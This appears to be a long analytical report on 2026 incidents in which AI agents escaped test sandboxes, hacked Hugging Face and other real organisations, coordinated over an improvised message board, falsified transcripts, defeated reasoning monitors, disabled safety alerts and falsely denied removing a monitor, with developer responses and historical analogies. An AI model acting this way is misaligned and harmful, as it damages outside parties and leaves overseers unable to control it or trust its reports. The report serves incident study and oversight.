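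*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon, but the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Argon once considered a forbidden shortcut and rejected it, reasoning that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason for it may not apply when no researcher is watching.

Running more tests does not solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never oversteps in those, but oversteps in 2% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will then measure a rate of 0.2%, while the rate in actual use is 2%. In a series of 122 runs, they would have a 78% chance of seeing no overstepping (0.998¹²² ≈ 0.78). With 54,000 runs, they would measure the 0.2% very precisely but still underestimate the rate in actual use by a factor of ten.

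A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it concludes that the people involved are fictional. AISI cannot yet determine when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed the scenario was made up, and its analysis so far has found evidence of both. In Trajectory Labs' tests, some agents realised that the copied website was not the real one and went looking for the original. This is evidence against the idea that agents overstep their limits only when they think nothing is real, although these agents may have thought the real site was also part of the exercise.

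Developers can give a model fewer clues that it is being tested by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness still limits what those results show. Testers can also read a model's step-by-step reasoning to see whether it mentions a test. But thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does somewhat worse on hard tasks. OpenAI wants auditing techniques that go beyond examining the reasoning.

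*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. The concern is reasonable, since a model that had only become better at recognising tests would also be flagged less often. Monitoring models in real use largely avoids this problem, and OpenAI is extending such monitoring widely. However, it detects misbehaviour only after someone has been affected.

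### Whether provocation exaggerates the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies while testing models with their safety filters turned off. The models also had open internet access, and a sceptic could object that a test like this provokes the behaviour it finds. AISI agrees that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested, and it does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

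This is a strong objection to treating 8% or 29.2% as the rate in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires multiplying the test result by how often the same conditions arise and how often the safeguards fail. If, for example, one ordinary task in 1,000 is as frustrating as AISI's challenge, agents overstep in 8% of those, and the filters stop nine attempts out of ten, the rate would be 0.001 × 0.08 × 0.1, or eight in a million tasks. Nobody has good figures for how often such tasks arise or how often the filters fail, so the real rate could easily be ten times higher or lower.

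The objection is weaker inside the companies that build the models, where containment matters most. Developers also switch off filters to measure what a model can do, and they set tasks that turn out to be impossible, as OpenAI did in July. AISI's conditions resembled that setting reasonably well. Disabled filters cannot explain Trajectory Labs' results, because it left the model's standard safeguards on. An instruction never to give up is also fairly close to what a customer might tell an agent that has to work overnight.

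Testers could measure the effect of provocation by changing one condition at a time, for instance by running the same challenge with and without a faulty prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a corrected prompt had cut the rate from 8% to 4%, they would need about 550 runs of each version, or 1,100 in total, compared with AISI's 122.

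## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI expected its test agents to hack, because the test, ExploitGym, measured hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers for the test. With the classifiers on, a model would score below its real ability, and the company might then release it with safeguards that were too weak.

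OpenAI has since said that it designed the test environment to prevent uncontrolled outside connections and to trace each model's network activity. The agents still needed ordinary software, so OpenAI ran an internal package store from which they could install programs without using the public internet.

The design relied on the lack of a direct internet connection to keep agents offline. But the package store had its own outside connections and became the agents' main route to the internet. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately, though many shared a login to the store and could leave files there for other agents to find.

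OpenAI had foreseen the danger in general terms. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to keeping AI under human control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, gave a much more specific warning on 1 July 2026, ten days before the intrusion. In a public talk described by The Stack, he said that models might try to take over the machine they run on in an "overzealous" attempt to help. To guard against this, OpenAI ran each sandbox in its own virtual machine. Bhardwaj had predicted the right behaviour, but his talk was about strengthening the sandbox's isolation, and the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use.

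### Signals from May to July

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company started testing it on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package store. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, turning the store into a message board.

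By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told. On the same day, other agents used login details that strangers had accidentally exposed to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion, but the July intrusion resembled it fairly closely.

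On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store to exchange messages and move around the network. The responders therefore knew much of what was happening two weeks before the attack. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but a likely one is that an alert about hacking is easy to discount during a hacking test.

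The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it late on 4 July. While repairing it the next day, staff found that someone had created an unauthorised account and taken administrator control. They took the store offline, built a new one, withdrew the shared login from new research work, closed the flaws they knew about and told the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The earliest runs that outside investigators later examined started at about 21:00 that evening, and an agent was on the internet by 00:06 the next morning.

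| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response at the time | Days until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get online through the package store | None reported | 73 |
| 26 May | An internal team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | None reported | 55 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the ExploitGym agents | Staff let the test continue | 23 |
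| 5 July | Staff find signs of administrator control over the store | Staff rebuild the store and resume tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks whether its own data are affected | 4 |
| 19 July | A security alert concerns OpenAI's own research systems | Staff stop the tests and find the link the next day | 1 |

OpenAI thus took about 55 days from the first internal observation, and 23 from the first security alert, to connect its agents with the intrusion. The intrusion began 46 days after the observation and 14 days after the alert, so OpenAI had that long to prevent it.

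The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* slightly overstates OpenAI's position in its headline. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But pausing the test on 27 June until somebody understood the message board would almost certainly have prevented this attack.

### Hugging Face noticed first

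Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the company suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruders had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

The alert of 19 July came from a different episode, in which agents running on another unreleased model were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, partly with material that the earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack,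 and its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, which OpenAI made public on 21 July.

OpenAI learned of its agents' role only because other agents set off an alarm six days after the attack ended, though Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack through the server name anyway. OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the attack because, according to The Decoder, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

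### How many agents took part

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents found the new message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

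Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. That rate may not hold for agents in general if they were invited to attack a stranger's servers, because those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them (700 out of at least 20,000).

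The agents organised themselves into roles. Some became coordinators who assigned work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Recruiters persuaded agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the group something. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help their peers. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some agents asked whether the attack was within scope, and one suggested that they needed permission.

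In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a workspace that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal Labs, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported a week after OpenAI's first statement.

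The attack had largely subsided before Hugging Face shut it out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs unexpectedly, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. If so, an accident limited the damage, which could have been considerably worse had the attack continued.

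### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments.

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each of them therefore came up about 47 times as often as each of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. If that is right, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 of these impossible tasks, presumably by cheating.

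Training had rewarded persistence. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and earned a high score for it. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as the run went on. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* notes that earlier in July Sam Altman had endorsed a comparison of the latest model to a rottweiler that would not let go of a problem. He meant it as praise. Persistence does help with hard tasks, but during ExploitGym the agents allowed to reason for longest were also more likely to end up on the message board.

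OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. The company had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed. When staff replaced the package store on 6 July, they erased the messages, but the model kept whatever it had learned from them. Agents had a new board running within a day of the tests resuming.

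The description "rare and unexpected" is hard to accept, because impossible tasks were a sizeable part of the test, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had already used a message board to get onto the internet in May and June. The July intrusion was larger than those incidents and, unlike them, had an outside victim.

Most of these facts were known within OpenAI, but to different people. One team had seen agents go online in May, and the on-call staff had learned about the message board in June. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Researchers who study industrial accidents call such a build-up of unconnected warnings "disaster incubation". OpenAI says part of the reason was that agents' misconduct did not fit neatly under either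 safety or security, so no single group was clearly responsible for the problem.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They hesitated to submit it because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score on the second day of testing without attacking Hugging Face.

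The investigators' explanation, that the agents wanted to understand the scorer, fits the evidence better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. If it is correct, keeping answer keys off the internet would have achieved little, though it would have removed much of the temptation for agents seeking solutions. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped under either explanation.

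The accounts also differ on whether the agents successfully falsified records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), although all of them were small, obvious tests of the technique. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. This matters because a monitor that relies on a falsified record may miss what the agents did.

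According to both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. In July, before either was published, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw reward hacking but no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. There is still no sign that the agents tried to mislead users, but at least a fifth of those studied were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, so the incident involved more deception than he could have known.

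The outside investigation also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators warn that they may have described events too charitably. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the training incidents in May and the company's own response. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but outsiders cannot tell what it may have left out.

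### Whether OpenAI had been warned

The Financial Times reported in July, as quoted by The Stack, that people had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to "a breakaway hacking incident". The warning came after earlier tests showed that models could escape and attempt real-world damage. OODA Loop, which reproduces the article's opening, attributes the story to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, only some of whom mentioned the warning. Staff in testing and security were reportedly "unsurprised" but badly frightened.

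Other outlets have repeated the claim without adding evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites the Financial Times, and Forsal.pl's *Model OpenAI przełamał zabezpieczenia* carries a Polish news agency's summary of the same article. OpenAI's August report supports part of the claim by confirming that agents had escaped in May, that staff had seen this and that training had rewarded such behaviour, but the company does not mention any warning about its training methods.

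Somebody at OpenAI quite likely raised the concern, given what staff had seen and what Bhardwaj discussed in public. It is unclear from the published accounts who gave the warning, who received it and how specific it was. A general remark that aggressive training was risky would have given managers little to act on, but a warning in June that agents were getting out through the package store would make the decision to continue much harder to defend.

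### A bad sandbox or a model that outgrew it

Many security specialists blamed the sandbox. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a live connection to the package store. He said a person or a separate agent could have fetched the software and stored it where the test agents could only read it. He added that high-security tests commonly use hardware that makes outbound traffic impossible. Newport also thinks the set-up was careless, and that OpenAI relaxed its usual precautions to catch up with Anthropic.

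OpenAI's later experiments give this view some support. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. Ordinary precautions would evidently have made a large difference, but they might not have been enough at this scale. A few of the 700 agents that attacked could still have done so, and a single agent found the login details that made the Hugging Face intrusion possible.

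The opposing view is that OpenAI built a reasonable sandbox for the models it knew, but the research model was too capable for it. The agents exploited previously unreported flaws in widely used software from an established supplier. Cirrone (2026) reports in *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged at a conference that engineers do not always know everything their models can do. If this view is right, better engineering helps only until the next model arrives. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after July proved insufficient in September, which is evidence for this view.

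According to Forsal.pl, an insider quoted by the Financial Times blamed both an underestimated model and poor security preparation. Underestimating the model is a fair explanation for the first escape in May, when OpenAI had little reason to expect that agents would use a package store to get out of the sandbox. It does not explain July well, because by then the company had seen agents get online, coordinate with one another and take administrator control. OpenAI closed the flaws they had used and restarted the test with the same model, many of the same impossible tasks and a package store that still connected to the outside.

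## Other incidents of 2026 and the developers' responses

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar break-ins in its own hacking tests. Staff began searching on 23 July and by the next day had found that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made the cases public on 30 July. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

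The tests took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, so Claude could reach real targets when it looked for its fictional ones.

In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records, according to the Hindustan Times. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real but continued.

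Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

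Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the newest of the three models had stopped and the oldest had not, but it cautioned that three cases without experimental controls prove little. A fourth case has since made the pattern look weaker, because an even older model reportedly tried to stop. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a hacking test. The Hindustan Times reports that the model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

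Anthropic had missed this case in July because its first search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and the company disclosed the case on 9 September.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed them to the test set-up but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence to preserve its belief that it was in a simulation, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after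 recognising that the company was real.

### A German wiki and dozens of other sites

OpenAI's other cases came out more slowly. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. OpenAI's disclosure rules followed on 16 September.

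*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties that its models might have affected them during training or testing. Some agents had broken through access controls or used login details that people had left exposed. Others had only posted what OpenAI calls "agent spam", material that website owners then had to clean up. On 25 September the company added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. It still considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case, but its review of past activity was unfinished.

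Government sites were among those affected. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government site, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that agents hacked or meddled with US government sites.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

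OpenAI and Anthropic have published most of the detail about such incidents that outsiders can examine, but other developers' models have also misbehaved. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

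### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 3 October, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. An employee had told it not to send any messages about its task on Slack, and the agent decided that the instruction covered safety alerts too. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying existing code, then told the programmer it had not removed it.

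OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October. The company said in a statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, that the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

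The agents may have taken their instructions too literally, or they may have a tendency to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so. OpenAI is testing for this tendency and says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It would help to compare how often agents drop monitors and other components when they copy code. If they drop monitors no more often than logging tools or spelling checks, carelessness is the more likely cause. The false denial is harder to explain as an overly literal reading of instructions, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

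Neither case harmed anyone outside OpenAI, but both matter because the company relies more on monitoring than it did before July. An agent that writes OpenAI's software can weaken that monitoring during its ordinary work. OpenAI says it is making the monitors harder to disable.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after its context (the text it was working from) was reset, but never ran them. The company suspects a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. If so, a safety measure caused the misconduct, and looking only for gaps in the sandbox would not have revealed the cause.

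### What the cases have in common

| Developer and model | Date and setting | Who found it | Time until public | Known harm | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January, hacking test | Anthropic, in August | About 8 months | Model read a user's personal information | Unintended internet access, motivated reasoning, recklessness |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | April to July, contractor's hacking test | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to 4 months | Access to several hundred rows of live data | As above |
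| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | April to July, contractor's hacking test | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to 4 months | Malicious code on 15 systems, stolen login details | As above |
| Anthropic, research model | April to July, contractor's hacking test | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to 4 months | One company's application compromised | As above |
| OpenAI, wiki agents | Before September | Outside researchers | Unclear; OpenAI had kept it private | About 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki | Misalignment ("agent spam") |
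| OpenAI, model in training | 20 September, offline training | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes | Days | Contact with an outside chatbot | Gap in network isolation |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 October, internal coding | OpenAI | 17 days | None outside OpenAI | Instruction read too broadly |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 6 October, internal coding | OpenAI | 14 days | None outside OpenAI | None it finds satisfying |
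| OpenAI, email scripts | Autumn, a few weeks before disclosure | OpenAI | A few weeks | None; the scripts never ran | Possibly training against prompt injection |

In all four of Anthropic's cases, the connection was already open, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. The company admitted that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. Three of the cases came from one contractor's environments, a small example of a common-cause failure. A contractor that tests models for several developers could pass the same mistake on to all of them.

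Both companies also monitored their tests less closely than other work. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. At the time of the July intrusion, OpenAI did not monitor its tests by default. Hacking tests are risky because they run a persistent model, with its filters off, against a difficult target thousands of times. The lighter monitoring was still understandable, because a test with fictional targets looks harmless.

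Detection seems to have become much faster, from seven months for the January case to 15 minutes for the September one. Live monitoring probably accounts for much of this, but the table exaggerates the improvement because it can include an autumn incident only if somebody found it quickly. An October incident that takes as long to find and disclose as the January case did will become public in June 2027.

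Outsiders cannot be relied on to detect incidents that developers miss. They found the wiki posts, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. But the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, although the techniques were basic. Anthropic looked for its cases because OpenAI had published one, which is a good reason for companies to disclose incidents even when doing so embarrasses them.

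### What a list of incidents leaves out

Anthropic has taken the unusual step of giving the total number of runs it reviewed, which makes it possible to calculate a failure rate. The three incidents of July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The company later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the fourth case involved a single run, the total is seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

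These rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither measures how often a model attacks real systems when it has an open connection and cannot reach its assigned target, which is what a developer most needs to know. Anthropic would need to calculate that rate from only the runs that met both conditions. The wider search may also have passed over milder misconduct. SecurityWeek describes the search's result more narrowly, as no further cases "of comparable or greater severity", and in October Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on live websites.

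Counts over time are also hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to the Hindustan Times. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. If both figures cover 30 days, the totals are about 339 and 315, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two months with the same underlying rate. The August period also includes the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when far more people were looking for such incidents and reporting them.

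The record of incidents also depends on who reports and what they must report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. By that definition the email scripts belong in the record, but a company that reported only actual harm would leave them out. Even a company that reports everything it finds will miss the agents that hide their actions best, which are the most important ones to catch.

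### Pauses, halted tests and a shelved release

As soon as it learned of the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. SecurityWeek attributes these delays to both the intrusion and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

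Business Standard reports that OpenAI's second pause followed the breach of 20 September, in which a model training in a supposedly offline environment contacted another company's chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During that time, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Engadget reports that Astra had shown more deception than its predecessors in internal tests.

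Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day staff found the first suspicious transcripts. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks. By 31 August it had resumed hacking tests inside and outside the company and most of the training. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them.

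Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with weaker filters now have to meet new conditions. Before every test, they should check that the sandbox is sealed and that the task is solvable in principle. A monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access"). This small change is sensible because a false statement about the connection gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, whereas an instruction would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

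Both companies have brought in outside investigators. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to agree. OpenAI links the plan to commitments it made at the White House.

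### Whether warnings were enough

Anthropic's actions are the better evidence that developers act before anyone gets hurt. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and fixed those before using them again. That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The freeze and the reassignments were considerable sacrifices for a company racing its competitors, and Anthropic made them before it knew of any break-in.

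Anthropic believes the spring clean-up may have prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's released models did nothing comparable. The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to dangerous conduct. It is much weaker evidence that the clean-up prevented such conduct, because it compared ordinary models with one trained only on flawed environments added for the experiment. Anthropic's real training without the clean-up would have fallen somewhere between the two.

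Events in the same months also support the opposite reading, that developers act fully only after harm. Anthropic and OpenAI made their broadest halts only after models had broken into other parties' systems. While Anthropic was repairing its training environments, evidence of the January break-in went unread in its transcripts. The company concedes that its security drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its human reviewers had also dismissed some of the monitors' warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. At OpenAI, staff had let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June.

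OpenAI responded differently to similar events in May and September. In May, an internal team saw an agent on the internet without permission, and the work continued. In September, a model reached one outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The September event did little damage, so the company had become more willing to act on a warning. The July intrusion and the public attention that followed brought about this change, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from learning from the intrusion and how much from public scrutiny.

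Developers have acted early on warnings that appeared where they were already looking, such as in a training run or a pre-release test, but have been slow when nobody was responsible for checking the place where the warning appeared. "Only after harm" is therefore too harsh as a general rule. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of a warning, and it fits this pattern, since OpenAI routinely tests models before release and acted on what it found. But withholding a release protects customers, and nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened during training, testing or internal use, before any customer was involved.

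## Technologies whose makers did not foresee the effects

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to explain why people misjudge the effects of their own plans. His paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gives five causes. The first is ignorance, which may mean that nobody has the relevant knowledge or only that the people acting have not taken the time to get it. Merton had some sympathy with them, since anyone who tried to learn everything before acting would never act. The second is error, often the assumption that what worked before will work again in new circumstances. Third, some people want an immediate result so badly that they ignore other effects. Fourth, some act because their basic values demand it and do not consider the consequences. Fifth, a public prediction can defeat itself by changing what people do. Merton's example was Marx's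 forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so slowed the process.

Merton also warned that people can invent a purpose afterwards to fit the result, as when a rider falls off his horse and claims he meant to dismount.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, asked when a society can still correct such a mistake. His answer, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, was that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people then know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into the economy, and these steps also make it hard to give up.

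To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to choose many small installations over a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. They also suggest that knowledge of similar past decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about a new technology.

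### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb of a new design at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb produced a yield of 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6.

*Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives the usual account, in which the designers assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would react. But fast neutrons can also break up lithium-7 and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that feeds the explosion.

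Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. They agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 in early 1954. A paper published on the day of the test estimated tritium production from lithium-7 by one route, and by July Los Alamos had a figure for tritium production more than six times as high. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Outsiders can't easily check calculations made with weapons software, but Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, got similar results, which is some evidence that they are right. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, and they think the real cause may never be fully understood.

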